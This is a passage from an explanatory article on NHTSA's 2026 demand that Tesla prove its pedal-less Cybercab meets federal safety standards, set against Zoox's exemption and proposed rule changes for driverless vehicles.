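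Less than two weeks later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to justify the certification under oath (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) describes 21 requests for information and possible penalties of up to $139 million.

Tesla's hardest question is about brakes, because the Cybercab has no foot control for them and the current standard requires one until NHTSA completes its proposed change. The agency also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them, which could breach the ban on disabling required safety equipment.

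Other questions concern mirrors, the gear display and the requirement that turn signals cancel when the steering wheel turns back. Tesla may have a better argument on some of these. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Bloomberg that federal standards don't require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly.

Tesla answered NHTSA by the 30 October deadline and asked it to keep the answers confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the response contains no information. Only a 30-page guide for emergency services is public, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. The guide describes driving on highways and on urban and rural roads, in up to moderate rain, fog or snow, but it doesn't explain how Tesla certified the car. NHTSA's chief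 counsel can require a public version. The agency has not said that the Cybercab breaches any standard.

Zoox waited about 11 months for permission and accepted a limit on its fleet, while Tesla began charging passengers at once and has no such limit. If NHTSA finds no breach, or takes years to decide, other companies will have little reason to apply for permission before launching. A large penalty or a recall would give them more reason to do so.

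Even a finding against Tesla might say little about how well the Cybercab drives, because the reported questions are about its equipment.

NHTSA expects that exemptions like Zoox's may no longer be necessary once it has updated its standards for vehicles without human controls. The SELF DRIVE Act would go further by forbidding standards that require manual controls in a fully driverless vehicle, as long as passengers can order it to stop safely and get out. It makes sense to drop requirements for equipment that nobody will use, but unless the driving tests are ready by then, these changes would end the only federal review that a robotaxi without pedals must now pass before it can legally carry paying passengers.
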